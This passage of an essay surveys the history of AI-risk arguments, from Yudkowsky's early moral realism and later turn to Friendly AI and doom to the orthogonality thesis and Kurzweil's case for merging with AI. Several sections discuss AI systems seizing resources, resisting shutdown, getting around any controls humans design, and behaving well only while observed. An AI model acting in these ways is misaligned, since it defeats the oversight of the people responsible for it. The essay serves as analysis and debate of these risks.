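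Two weeks later Yudkowsky told the Extropians that they needn't fear superintelligences, which he called Powers. He argued that any goal-driven mind has an ultimate goal by which it judges the smaller ones. A smart enough Power would question all its goals and look for the correct ultimate goal, the meaning of life. He conceded that he couldn't disprove the existence of Powers without ethics. In his view, whether a Power would obey the ethics it discovered depended on how far it could redesign itself and on where its "pleasure centers" sat in its mind. But his "professional opinion" was that any Power smart enough to threaten humanity would obey.

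This 1996 post is more cautious than the position Yudkowsky later remembered holding. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, his 2008 essay reconstructing his early argument, he recalls assuming that any mind that worked out what it should do would clearly be bound by it. Yet in 1996 he had noticed that this depends on how the mind is built. That objection would later change his mind, but he did not pursue it then.

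A year later, in *Ethics and Morality*, Yudkowsky (1997) argued without his earlier hedging that right and wrong are facts like those of physics, and that goals can be true or false in the same way as beliefs. He suggested asking a religious friend whether God could make the Holocaust good by decree. A friend who says no has admitted that right and wrong don't depend even on God's will. Yudkowsky also argued that evolution gave us our moral feelings without regard to the moral facts, so our feelings are no guide to them. He concluded that, for all anyone knew, the Holocaust was wonderful and liberty the greatest evil. He said he would like to find out, which was why he put so much effort into enhancing intelligence.

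The argument has an obvious weakness, because it starts from the friend's certainty that nobody could make the Holocaust good and concludes that such convictions are worthless. It also shows how odd Yudkowsky's optimism was, since he was confident that the machine would do the right thing but claimed to have no idea what that was.

### The argument that could not lose

People on the mailing list asked what would happen if there were no moral facts for the machine to find. Yudkowsky developed an argument that this possibility didn't matter, and he reconstructs it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*.

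Yudkowsky argued at first that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth the same, so we can ignore that possibility when deciding what to do. If life does have a meaning, humans have failed to find it after thousands of years, so we need a superintelligence to find it for us, and it will then act on what it finds. Building one is therefore right if anything is. On this view, someone who objects that the machine might wipe out humanity must be claiming either that doing so is right, in which case we shouldn't object, or that nothing is right, in which case there is no reason not to build it.

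The argument is easier to assess with numbers, which here are only illustrations. Let *p* be the chance that life has a meaning and *D* the gain from building a superintelligence if it does. If life has no meaning, building it gains nothing. The expected gain is then

*p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *D*.

With *p* = 0.5 and *D* = 10, the answer is 5. If meaning is very unlikely, say *p* = 0.01, the answer drops to 0.1 but is still positive, so the conclusion is to build however sceptical the objector is.

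Yudkowsky remembered this accurately. In *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS* (1998), he gave "moderate probability" to the possibility that life is meaningless and predicted that a superintelligence would go quiet once it became certain of this. He summed up the consequences as "Who cares?" and noted that the possibility "cancels out" of decisions about where to put one's effort.

The trouble is that these aren't the only possibilities. Perhaps there is no cosmic meaning for a machine to discover, but things still matter because they matter to human beings. In that case a machine that wipes us out destroys everything of value. Let *q* be the chance of this, and *L* the loss. The expected gain from building becomes

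*p* × *D* − *q* × *L*.

If *p* = 0.5, *D* = 10, *q* = 0.2 and *L* = 100, the result is 5 − 20 = −15. With *p*, *D* and *L* at these values, building is a bad bet whenever *q* is above 5 per cent. Yudkowsky had no argument that *q* was lower, because he hadn't considered it. Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because heaven would be infinitely good, fails in a similar way because it overlooks the possibility of a god who rewards only unbelievers.

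Yudkowsky left out the possibility of a meaningless universe partly because he thought of utility, the decision theorist's measure of value, as a substance that outcomes contain. A meaningless universe would contain none, so there would be nothing to lose. But utility in decision theory only records which outcomes an agent prefers and how strongly. Adding 100 to the utility of every outcome changes no decision, so, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008, his argument would have worked just as well if everything were equally meaningful. The argument ignores the meaningless case because it treats all outcomes there as equal, but they aren't equal to anyone who would rather not die.

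He also relied on motivational internalism. Suppose that if life has a meaning and the machine finds it, there is only an even chance that the machine will care, and that an uncaring machine has a value of −30. The expected gain, even if we ignore the possibility that value depends on humans, is now 0.5 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30) = −5. And he assumed that any reasoning that could compel every possible mind must be what humans mean by "right". Even if such reasoning existed, it might compel every mind to do something we would call monstrous.

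One standard objection is that factual reasoning can't yield an "ought" unless it starts from one. Yudkowsky replied that the same logic would prove that nothing exists, since every cause needs an earlier cause. Things do exist, so arguments of that form must be flawed. He considered morality, existence and consciousness hard problems that were probably connected. For example, the feeling of pleasure seemed one of the best candidates for something good in itself, so understanding morality might first require understanding feeling.

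At the time, Yudkowsky was sure that conscious experience could not arise from any computation. He thought the brain must use some unknown physics, perhaps quantum mechanics combined with the time loops that general relativity seems to permit. He believed humans could use this physics but not understand it, which gave him another reason to build a superintelligence. This was strange, because on his own view a program on an ordinary computer would feel nothing, at least until it designed itself better hardware. In 2008 he mocked these ideas, though Pearce still believes something similar.

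### Why he did not see the gap

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky blames a double standard. He was good at refuting other people, and he writes that he would have found the flaw in his own position if he had treated it the same way. His early posts support this account. In the 1996 post about Powers, he explained that he rejected an idea once he found a flaw in it, because a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, but he didn't think to test his own reasoning this way.

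In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed to finish a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that weapons based on nanotechnology would kill everyone first. He defined failure as any event that sterilised the Earth and "thus permanently" prevented the singularity. Widespread war and billions of deaths would "probably count as at least a partial failure".

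He expected the AI to improve very quickly once it got started. In the 1998 analysis he described a loop in which greater intelligence lets the AI make its own code more efficient, and greater efficiency makes it more intelligent. If each gain allows another half as large, the gains (1, ½, ¼ and so on) add up to only 2, and the AI's improvement levels off. If each gain allows another that is ten per cent larger, growth continues until something else limits it. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI would level off somewhere below human intelligence, then break through and quickly surpass us. Max More doubted that this jump would happen, and Yudkowsky conceded that More could be right.

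Yudkowsky still believed in a hard takeoff, but he changed his mind about what goals a superintelligence would have. He therefore came to fear the speed of the takeoff, which he had once welcomed.

### Bostrom's advice

In December 1998 Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list that if something is really the moral thing to do, we can rely on superintelligences to do it. Bostrom replied that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He agreed that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognise good and bad, but said that whether it would act on that knowledge was "a different question". He concluded that people should build strong moral drives into the machine and link them to a morality that places great value on human survival.

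Yudkowsky called building in values "exactly the wrong answer". He objected that the programmers might make a mistake, or that two of the values might conflict. He asked Bostrom to define "human", and imagined a machine with too rigid a definition. It would keep people alive for trillions of years, forbid them to upload themselves or even relieve their boredom, and leave them screaming. He put the chance of reaching paradise by building in values at 1 per cent, or 0.01 per cent if humans who enhanced themselves needed the same restraints. He thought it better to program the AI "to seek out *correct* answers", whatever they turned out to be.

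A program that searches for something needs a test for whether it has found it. A chess program can detect checkmate because someone wrote down the rules. A program that searches for the correct morality needs a test for correct moralities, and whoever writes that test has already made the choice that Yudkowsky wanted to leave to the machine.

Bostrom (1998) replied that a superintelligence could work out what people mean by words such as "good", so the programmers would only need to make it want to live by that meaning. He suggested a clause letting humans overrule the machine by democratic vote. Yudkowsky had compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, and Bostrom proposed climbing into the driver's seat while it was still moving slowly. He said we should favour humans even if doing so were slightly immoral, because we want to survive. He also recommended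 this as insurance, arguing that if human life turned out to have great moral value, letting a selfish superintelligence destroy it would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did.

The insurance argument includes the possibility that Yudkowsky's calculation left out, so he had heard of it four years before he says he woke up. In hindsight, Bostrom was right that a machine could know what is good and not care. Yudkowsky also correctly saw that a slightly wrong description of human values could be disastrous if something very powerful acted on it, but in 1998 he took the difficulty of specifying values as a reason not to try. He later came to believe both points, and together they make up most of his case for doom.

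Yudkowsky did think that a young AI needed restraints. In March 1999 he described a nearly absolute injunction, apparently against acts such as wiping out humanity, that would stop applying once the AI became superintelligent. He thought a superintelligence would no longer need it.

### Friendly AI as a precaution

Yudkowsky's first real doubt was small. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he recalls thinking in 2000 that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. By his own logic this preference didn't matter, since nothing would matter if life were meaningless. But it gave those people a reason to support another project, and he hated the idea of a fight over the singularity. He was also thinking of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute. Atkins would probably rather not die, whether or not life had a meaning, and Yudkowsky didn't want to take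 money from a man who might regret giving it.

Yudkowsky began to design a fallback morality for an AI to use if it found no meaning of life. He says in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that his reasons hardly matter. The change mattered because he was now working full time on how to write a morality into a machine, and could no longer leave the hard part to the mysterious rightness of the universe.

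The near-book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out how to make an AI friendly once it is advanced enough to make real-world plans. The design had to keep working however intelligent the AI became, so it couldn't rely on keeping the AI stupid or lying to it, and the designers shouldn't count on restraining it by force. Goertzel, then chief technology officer of Webmind, called the document the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

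Some of the old hope survived in it. An ideal Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. If a later researcher wrote a better book with a completely different philosophy, the AI would be wise enough to rebuild itself to match. In 1997 Yudkowsky had trusted a superintelligence to see past human error about morality because moral truth would compel it. He now wanted to design that ability into the AI, and he required it to keep to the ordinary sense of friendliness, such as "not killing off humans", along the way.

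In 2008 Yudkowsky remembered treating Friendly AI in 2001 as something one did to be on the safe side, but his 2001 text sounds more worried. He wrote that failure could have "arbitrarily large" negative consequences and that the future of humanity was at stake. He also described an AI that exterminates humanity while turning the whole solar system into computers to solve a mathematical problem. He attributed this example to an imaginary sceptic and answered that everyone who hears the story knows the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. If an AI could fully understand whatever lets us judge that, he suggested, the design might not need compromises. He was still quick to assume that an AI that understood friendliness would care about it.

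Yudkowsky wasn't yet ready to disown his earlier views. In January 2002 he still referred a list member to his page on the meaning of life, calling it only "a bit obsolete". This fits his later description of himself in that period as retreating a foot at a time and never admitting he had been wrong.

### The unfinished story

A draft of Yudkowsky's paper "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" went online in 2002. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls that a reader named Emil Gilliam noticed that the AI it described was organised much like the human mind, and asked whether Yudkowsky was staying too close to the human model. Yudkowsky replied that the alternative, which he called a "Completely Alien Mind Design", was probably too difficult because engineers wouldn't understand what they were building. He came to regard this as an excuse, writing that people who don't understand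 flight suppose that a flying machine needs feathers.

The paper contrasted human intelligence, which looks ahead, with natural selection, which is blind. These were the only two things Yudkowsky knew of that could produce complicated designs. He found a third while writing a science fiction story about a physical effect that worked across time and forced a particular outcome to happen. If C must happen, then so must B, which leads to C, and A, which leads to B. A device that guaranteed a winning lottery ticket would also guarantee which balls came up, and whatever small disturbance in the air made them come up. It would do this without having a mind or any desire to make the ticket holder rich.

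Yudkowsky arrived at the general idea of an optimisation process by asking what three examples had in common. Natural selection steers the world towards organisms that leave descendants, an engineer steers it towards a working bridge, and the device steers it towards your winning ticket, although only the engineer has a mind.

It changed his view of values because ordinary words for intelligence make people imagine a person. Someone told that intelligence means achieving goals may naturally ask whether a really intelligent being would see that its goals were foolish, or realise that its programmers had meant something else. These questions make no sense when asked about the lottery device. Yudkowsky now pictured an AI as an engine with a model that predicts the outcomes of actions and a function that scores those outcomes. If someone replaces the scoring function, the same engine steers just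 as effectively towards different outcomes.

The story only partly supports his conclusion. It shows that something could steer the future without understanding morality, but not that a mind could steer as well as a superintelligence without that understanding, because the most powerful of his three examples is imaginary. Of the three, only human intelligence does physics and politics, and humans do sometimes question their goals.

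He then saw that his 1997 design would have killed everyone for nothing. It would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". In 1998, by contrast, he had expected a superintelligence that found life meaningless to become inactive. A likely explanation for the difference is that the machine would never become certain that life was meaningless. Yudkowsky himself thought it moderately probable that nothing mattered, but he ignored that possibility as long as it fell short of 100 per cent. A machine that reasoned as he did would keep collecting computers and energy in case the meaning of life required them, and if there were no such meaning, it would never have a use for them.

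Only Yudkowsky can vouch for the story's role. A reader who commented on the essay thought that most of the change had happened about a year earlier, and remembered feeling "intense relief" when Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI came out. Both accounts may be right, since Yudkowsky had visibly changed what he was working on by 2001 but may not have changed what he expected to happen until the following year.

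### Stopping

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) says he realised in late 2002 that he had to stop and admit he wasn't ready to write an AI. He thought he would lose the respect of other AGI researchers, since they admired people who had code, or who at least claimed to need only funding.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky says he had never really believed that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He had argued carefully that pressing on was the wisest choice, that his project was better than its rivals, and that some risk was acceptable. Even if all of that was true, the machine could still kill everyone. He decided that only one rule would have saved him while he was still ignorant: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

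Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, commented beneath the essay that this was risky in practice. He argued that someone who tries to make AI friendly without a concrete design will probably miss important things. He also thought that solving the problem would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that waited was unlikely to be first. Yudkowsky replied that doing the right thing is the purpose of the whole machine, so friendliness is not a part to be added to it. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know it is a good place to be.

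Legg was right about the race, since other organisations built the most capable AI systems and Yudkowsky's institute did not. But that doesn't answer Nesov, because if the first AGI kills everyone, its builders gain nothing by winning. Legg's argument works only if his own group would be at least somewhat safer than whoever would otherwise come first, and every group in the race can believe this about itself.

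### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

Yudkowsky had arrived at what Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in his 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will". Bostrom argued that a mind with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He wrote "more or less" because there are exceptions. For example, a very simple mind can't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long.

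Ordinary software supports the thesis. A chess program searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program becomes equally good at losing, and nothing in the search prevents this. A clever enough machine would also have a reason to keep its original goal. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considers rewriting itself to care about people. It would reject the change because it predicts that the rewritten machine would make fewer paperclips.

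In a 2008 comment on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a reader called Roko objected to Yudkowsky's picture, arguing that not every mind is an optimiser. He gave the example of a world with two states, A and B, and a program that switches between them forever. No way of scoring the two states explains the switching, because the program should stay in whichever state scores higher, and if they score the same it has no reason to switch. Another commenter proposed scoring whole histories, so that endless switching gets 1 and everything else gets 0. Roko replied that this method would make anything a maximiser, so the word would no longer be informative. He also saw no evidence that minds able to rewrite themselves tend to become optimisers, and thought it dangerous to commit to building one.

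Yudkowsky agreed that not all minds are good optimisers and that humans are "hacks", but said that "the insight is the insight". Roko's point doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which needs only some possible minds to be both powerful and indifferent to us. But it weakens the step from "a perfect optimiser with the wrong goal would be fatal" to "the machines that people build will be fatal", since those machines may be as untidy as we are. This is limited comfort, because humans are very untidy optimisers and have still wiped out many species without really intending to.

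Moral realists, who believe in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, have a different objection to orthogonality. A superintelligence would be extremely good at discovering facts, including facts in physics and mathematics that no human has suspected, so it would be surprising if it missed the moral ones. And if recognizing a moral fact involves being motivated to act on it, as internalists hold, a mind that recognized all the moral facts would be good. Orthogonality would then fail at the highest levels of intelligence, where it matters most.

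Bostrom replied in 2012 that even if the realist is right, and a mind which doesn't respond to moral facts lacks some part of full rationality, a machine might lack that part and still be superb at prediction and planning. It would be just as dangerous if we refused to call it truly rational. The realist can answer that planning may require the missing part, so such a machine would fail at other things too. The chess program doesn't settle this, because it has no general understanding. The question is partly empirical, and experiments on the values of AI systems bear on it.

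In 1996 the young Yudkowsky argued on the realist's side by pointing out that people join nunneries. Evolution built humans to reproduce, yet some give that up for a goal they see as higher, so perhaps a machine would also rise above its original goals. But reproduction was never the nun's own goal. Evolution selected her ancestors for having children, and this produced a creature with many desires and a capacity for devotion, which can lead away from having children. She follows her own values when she enters the convent. The example therefore shows how far a creature's values can stray from the process that shaped it, which is a problem for anyone hoping to shape an AI.

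Even if moral realism is true and a superintelligence would act morally, the case for optimism also requires that the moral facts favour keeping humans alive. In 1998 Yudkowsky thought they might not. He told Bostrom that it would be immoral to ensure that superintelligences were kind to humans.

### From writing goals to growing them

An argument for disaster needs two claims besides the orthogonality thesis: that the people who build the machine will probably fail to give it the goal they intended, and that a machine with some other goal will harm us. Bostrom's paper gave a reason to expect harm. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so machines with very different goals would tend to seize resources and resist being switched off. Yudkowsky's 1997 design is an extreme case, because it would have had no final goal and would have pursued only things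 that are useful for reaching goals.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that we will fail to give a superintelligence the goals we intend, and that if anyone builds one with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die. In 2002 Yudkowsky worried that a programmer would write the wrong scoring function. He and Soares now point out that nobody writes one. Companies train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well in tests, and no one can tell from those numbers what goals it will have when it is much more powerful. They compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for eating nourishing food and produced people who enjoy sweeteners with no nourishment in them.

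Goertzel has rejected the book's conclusion that everyone must die. One can accept the comparison between evolution and AI training and still doubt that conclusion, because AI companies deliberately train their systems on human writing and correct them when they misbehave, whereas evolution had no intentions. Soares and Yudkowsky answer that a system can learn to give the answers its trainers like without adopting their goals. That is possible, as Bostrom argued in 1998, but it doesn't justify near-certainty that everyone will die.

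Yudkowsky's history is some reason to be cautious about his confidence. In 2008, a reader named Cormac asked him how much his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. Yudkowsky had once been very sure of a long argument with a bad premise, and the case for doom is also a long argument. But the two mistakes wouldn't be equally bad. If he was wrong in 1997, his project could have killed everyone. If he is wrong now and people listen to him, they will wait longer for whatever good a superintelligence would do, and some who might have been saved will die in the meantime. That would be a serious loss, though people could still change their minds.

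Yudkowsky has reversed his position on regulating AI as completely as his forecast. In *The Plan to Singularity* he told his allies to oppose attempts to regulate AI and to evade the rules if they passed, and he was prepared for the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He and Soares now want governments to agree on a worldwide ban and enforce it.

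## From 1999: Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI

In a 2017 talk, which appears in full in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, Kurzweil said that banning AI or slowing it down was "really not the right approach" and that people should guide it instead. He expects people to merge with AI by joining their brains to it, so he rejects the picture of humanity and a superintelligence as two separate sides. If he is right, the superintelligence would be people, which makes it easy to answer Yudkowsky's question about what a superintelligence would do to them.

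Kurzweil argued in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that people will merge with AI, and he has repeated the argument with few changes since.

### From a price curve to a merged mind

Kurzweil began forecasting to time his inventions. In 1981 he charted how many calculations per second an inflation-adjusted dollar had bought since the 1890 census. He used a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and the points lay close to one. He could see no effect of either world war on the chart. He calls the pattern the law of accelerating returns and attributes it to engineers using each generation of an information technology to build the next.

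In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil says that a dollar buys 75 quadrillion times as much computation as it did in 1939. That is about 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every eighteen months. In 2017 he used a faster rate, with the price of computing halving every year.

To predict a date for human-level AI from this curve, he needed to know how much computing a brain does. In 1999 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each, and by 200 calculations per second at each connection. This gave 20 million billion calculations per second, two thousand times Moravec's estimate. Two thousand is about eleven doublings, so if computing doubles every year, the larger figure delays the date by only eleven years.

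Kurzweil expected engineers to create the software by scanning the brain in finer and finer detail and copying its methods. The language models of the 2020s use the rough idea of a network of neurons, but their designers trained them on enormous amounts of text without first working out how the brain processes language. AI therefore needed less neuroscience than Kurzweil expected. The difference also matters for his optimism, because a machine modeled on the human brain would resemble us more closely than one trained only on our writing.

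He bases the last step on evolution. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that about two million years ago our ancestors acquired more neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which made language, music and humour possible. The skull could not keep growing, because birth would have become impossible. Kurzweil wants to continue the expansion outside the skull. Robots the size of blood cells would travel into the brain through its capillaries and connect the top layer of the neocortex to digital neurons in the cloud. People would think with these neurons directly rather than consult them as they consult a phone.

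### A fixed date with a moving definition

In his first book on AI, Kurzweil predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence between the early 2020s and the late 2030s. In 1999 he settled on 2029, and in 2005 he predicted the singularity for 2045. He has kept both dates while other people changed theirs. By his account, experts at a Stanford conference on his 1999 prediction expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years. The consensus at a 2006 conference was fifty years, and by 2017 it was twenty to thirty. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, a summary of a podcast interview, reports that he was still predicting 2029 in January 2026, though by then some people thought he was too cautious.

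However, he has changed what he expects in 2029. In 2017 he equated human-level AI with passing a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In the 2026 interview he required expert ability in thousands of fields. Although the new standard is harder to meet, the unchanged date is less impressive than it looks because he is no longer predicting the same thing.

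His descriptions of the singularity vary too. In an October 2025 lecture, reported in MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he said merging with AI would expand our intelligence a millionfold by 2045. Three months later he said the next ten years would bring his "definition of singularity", with everyone at least a thousand times more intelligent. The two forecasts fit together well, because a thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings and a millionfold gain about twenty. At one doubling a year, the first would arrive about a decade before the second.

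He has been less accurate about physical objects. In 2017 he expected people to print clothes from free downloaded designs by the early 2020s, and builders to routinely snap together printed modules later in the decade. Neither has become normal. This is a bad sign for the merger, which depends on a physical device working safely inside a living brain.

### Bill Joy's alarm

The best-known early attack on Kurzweil's vision of the future came from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998, read part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and was horrified. He published his response, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in *Wired* in April 2000.

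Joy was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. An engineered virus or a self-copying robot could multiply by itself, and a small group with the right knowledge might be able to make one, whereas a nuclear weapon explodes only once and takes rare materials and a large organisation to build. He concluded that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research. He also doubted that merging would save anybody, because he thought that if we downloaded ourselves into our technology, the result would probably not be human in any sense we would understand.

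Kurzweil agreed that most of the dangers were real but rejected the proposal to give up whole fields of research. He argued that this would deprive sick and poor people of the benefits, that only a totalitarian government could enforce it, and that the work would continue underground, leaving responsible scientists unable to develop defences. He was willing to give up specific technologies, such as nanomachines that can reproduce in the wild. In 2017 he said that people who think about these technologies should feel delight, then alarm, and finally a "moral imperative" to continue.

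In his 2005 book, Kurzweil argued that defences can keep up, citing computer viruses, which also copy themselves but which engineers have mostly kept under control. That is a fair answer to Joy's fear of a small group of malicious people. But the people who write computer viruses are about as clever as the people who fight them, so the example is weak evidence that defenders could stop an attacker much more intelligent than any of them.

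### "It did not come from Mars"

Kurzweil's favourite reply to people who fear AI is that it is one of us. In 2017 he said that it was "not an alien invasion of intelligent machines from Mars". He later wrote that AI is evolving from within us and "will reflect our humanity", and in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) he repeated that it "did not come from Mars".

He uses this image for two different arguments. The first is that AI will have human values because people make it out of human knowledge. The second, which he made in *The Singularity Is Near*, is that AI will be so deeply embedded in our bodies and brains that its values will be ours, because it will be us. The second argument is much stronger, but it holds only once people have merged with AI.

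The argument from origins is weak as a general rule, because drug-resistant bacteria also evolved within our civilisation and do not reflect anyone's values. It is stronger for language models, which learn directly from human writing, but that writing contains cruelty as well as kindness. When a Senate staffer asked Kurzweil about the hostility that machines pick up from the internet, he replied that AI learns people's biases along with everything else, and that researchers were working hard to remove them. He thought AI could end up less biased than the people it learned from.

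That may be true, but it abandons the argument that human origins are enough. If researchers have to remove some of what a machine learns from us, someone must decide what to keep and then check that the machine has kept it. The other AI figures Fortune quotes seem to regard this work as unfinished. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is nervous about people who believe they have solved it because their model is "a nice guy", and asks, "aligned to whose values?" Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a written constitution that encourages the company's model to think of itself as an ethical person. Anthropic would have little need for one if human origins were enough. A machine can also learn what people value without valuing it, a difficulty that Moravec faced too.

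### A billion users and a school desk

In late 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race, and Elon Musk compared building it to summoning a demon. Kurzweil replied in *Time* that December that AI was already in the hands of one or two billion people, whereas films about AI show one or two groups fighting over a single powerful machine. He made a similar point at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2017, where he put the number of smartphones at three billion and praised Google for publishing its AI software.

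Distributing AI widely protects people much better against a human tyrant than against a flaw in the AI itself. If a billion people each had an AI that acted in their interest, nobody could easily overpower them. But a few companies train the models, and every copy of a model has the same hidden faults, so a billion people using the same model don't have a billion independent AIs.

Kurzweil also argues from dangers that humanity has already survived. As a child in the 1950s he took part in nuclear drills in which pupils hid under their desks with their hands behind their heads. "And it worked," he joked in 2017. But survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can survive a serious risk once by luck, and nobody would be around to give talks about a nuclear war that had killed everyone.

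Kurzweil's best case is biotechnology. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering, and Kurzweil claimed in 2017 that abuse of biotechnology had so far harmed nobody, by accident or on purpose. This was an overstatement. Jesse Gelsinger, who was eighteen, died in 1999 in a gene therapy trial that regulators later found had broken its own safety rules. But the large epidemics of engineered disease that people feared have not happened. Kurzweil had recently attended an AI conference at Asilomar, where the participants signed a set of principles. He admitted that many were vague, but said the biotechnology guidelines had also started out vague and become stricter over time.

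Kurzweil leaves out how the first Asilomar conference came about. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks, and the colleagues did. His model for guiding a technology without slowing it down therefore began with a voluntary pause in research. Advanced AI could also look for ways around the precautions people take against it, which a warhead or a virus can't do.

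### If nothing can hold it

Kurzweil knows that AI differs from earlier dangers in this way. In *The Singularity Is Near* he conceded that no purely technical strategy can protect people from an unfriendly AI, because a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures designed by a lesser one. At the end of his 2017 talk, someone from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, asked him what technologists should do. He replied that "intelligence is inherently uncontrollable" and that no simple subroutine would keep an AI benign. He said the best strategy against something more powerful that wants to destroy you is to avoid getting into that situation, and the next best is to find an even more intelligent AI that is on your side.

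Most of this is consistent with Yudkowsky's views. He too had decided by 2001 that designers shouldn't count on controlling a superintelligence by force. He concluded that nobody should build one before knowing how to give it the right goals. Kurzweil instead concluded in 2005 that the best protection was an open society with free markets, in which technology advances in small steps and buyers accept or reject each one. In 2017 he added that we should "practice the kind of ethics and morality and values we'd like to see", because future AI will grow out of today's society. He called this strategy "not foolproof".

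Kurzweil's argument for relying on courts and markets is more convincing if we read it as a way to shape AI before it becomes too powerful to control. Car makers improve their brakes because customers avoid companies whose cars crash. In the same way, customers might reject each AI system that lies or does damage, and the systems that survive would become more trustworthy as they became more capable. The argument is weaker once a superintelligence exists, because courts and markets, like software, are the work of a lesser intelligence. If a superintelligence can get around any software we write, it can presumably get around a consumer boycott too.

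For this to work, faults have to show up while they are still small enough for people to survive them. An AI that behaved well only because it was being observed, and would behave differently once it was powerful, would sell well, so sales would not expose the fault. The steps also have to be small, and in a hard takeoff one of them would be enormous. Kurzweil's argument therefore covers only the period in which people can still correct their mistakes. After that, he can only hope that they did a good enough job earlier.

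Practising good values can have some effect on machines now that they learn from what people write. But the written record goes back thousands of years, and a decade of better behaviour would add very little to it. How developers use that record probably matters more.

Kurzweil eventually addressed this in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, whose chapter on dangers discusses alignment, the field of research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He distinguishes deliberate misuse from two kinds of accident. In outer misalignment, the programmers give the machine a goal that doesn't match what they want. In inner misalignment, the machine learns ways of reaching its goal that are harmful or that fail in new situations.

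Kurzweil describes several techniques that might help. In debate, AIs point out the flaws in one another's arguments, so a human judge doesn't have to find them alone. In iterated amplification, people use weaker AIs to help train a stronger one, which can then help train the next. In imitative generalisation, an AI learns how people draw conclusions from evidence and applies the same methods to problems that people can't judge. These proposals don't contradict his 2005 admission, because they aim to influence a machine's goals and reasoning, not to confine it afterwards. But nobody has shown that they work on a machine far more intelligent than its makers, and they take time. In his 2025 lecture he said that the threats of AI were real, and that "we are not doomed to fail".

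### The missing years

None of Kurzweil's arguments so far depends on people merging with AI. Unlike those arguments, the merger is supposed to leave no separate AI that could oppose people. But it protects people only if it happens no later than superintelligence arrives, and by Kurzweil's own dates it would happen afterward.

In his summary of the 2024 book, Kurzweil expects AI to "reach and immediately soar past" human intelligence by 2029 and the brain robots to arrive in the late 2030s. In 2017 he had predicted the link between brain and cloud for 2035, so the expected gap between human-level AI and that link has grown from about six years to eight or more.

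If the price of computing halves every year, as Kurzweil said in 2017, a dollar will buy 256 times as much of it in 2037 as in 2029. At the slower average rate since 1939, it will buy about 40 times as much. Hardware is not the same as intelligence, but Kurzweil believes that software improves exponentially too. By his reckoning, people with ordinary brains will spend those eight years alongside machines that started out more intelligent than they are and kept improving.

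In a 2017 blog post, Altman saw the problem more clearly than Kurzweil, who talks as if the merge were already on its way. Altman thought people might fail to merge in time. Torres (2026), in the hostile essay *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes him as saying that we can either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or work out how to merge successfully. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.

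Kurzweil's usual answer is that the merger has already begun. In 2017 he called smartphones "brain extenders" and said that whether a device sits inside or outside the skull is an "arbitrary distinction". This defence fails, because someone who hires a brilliant lawyer does not become one, and is in deep trouble if the lawyer is working for the other side. Kurzweil himself no longer treats the distinction as arbitrary. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a Californian company developing a brain interface. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he told the audience at the announcement that phones are a barrier that slows our access to AI.

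He could also reply that AI will make the brain link arrive sooner, because he expects simulated "digital trials" to replace trials on human patients, saving years. But then people would be relying on AI they have not yet merged with to design and test the devices that go into their heads. They would have to trust the AI before the merger, which was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

Kurzweil could also say that the machines of the 2030s will behave well until people catch up. They may, but people's safety during those years would then depend on that good behaviour, and he would need one of his other arguments to explain it.

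### Thirty patients

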